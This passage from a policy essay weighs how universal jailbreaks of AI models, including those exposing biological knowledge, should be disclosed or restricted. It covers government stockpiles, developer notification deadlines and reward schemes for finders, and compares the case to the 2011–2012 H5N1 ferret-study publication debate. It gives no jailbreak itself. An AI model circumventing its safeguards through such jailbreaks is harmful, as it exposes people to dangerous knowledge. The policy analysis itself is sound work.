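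Restricting universal jailbreaks from the moment they are found would make a government stockpile of them larger and harder to supervise. Finders would have strong legal reasons to report every jailbreak to officials, and few other people could lawfully see what the officials held. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring the receiving agency to notify every affected developer within, say, three days, and by forbidding it to pass jailbreaks to the NSA for offensive use. Prompt notice would also make the collection safer to keep, because a jailbreak is much less valuable to a thief once developers have patched it.

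### Withholding by choice

Scientists have sometimes withheld dangerous details without a law requiring it. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December a US government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the results without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board had no power to order this, but the journals held the papers during the debate that followed.

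The compromise depended on giving the full details to health officials and scientists who needed them, for instance to watch for the same mutations in wild birds. Nobody set up a workable way to decide who qualified. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and reversed its position, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The Dutch government still made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he sent his paper to *Science*. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

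The voluntary delay gave experts about six months to consider the risks, but it could not hold information back for long without a system for sharing it. Sharing a jailbreak is easier because the few developers who most need the string are easy to identify. They can also fix the flaw, whereas nobody could fix the ferrets' susceptibility to the virus. The case for indefinite secrecy was therefore stronger for the bird flu papers than for most jailbreaks, and the board still voted to publish the papers.

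Fouchier and Kawaoka cooperated partly because their careers depended on journals and public funding. Anthropic and OpenAI, which withheld their cryptographic findings in December 2026, also had reputations to protect. An anonymous jailbreaker who wants attention on X has much less to lose, and neither an embargo nor a clearinghouse can stop them from posting a jailbreak the day they find it.

A secrecy law might deter some of these people, especially those who live in the United States and use their own names. Some of the same people might report privately if developers offered them public credit, a reward and a date on which they could publish. Nobody has tested how many would accept, because no major developer yet offers all three for biological jailbreaks. Developers could try this at little expense before Congress made it a crime to publish a jailbreak. A finder who intends to sell to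 criminals would probably ignore both the offer and the secrecy law, and Congress could punish that sale without restricting anyone else's speech.
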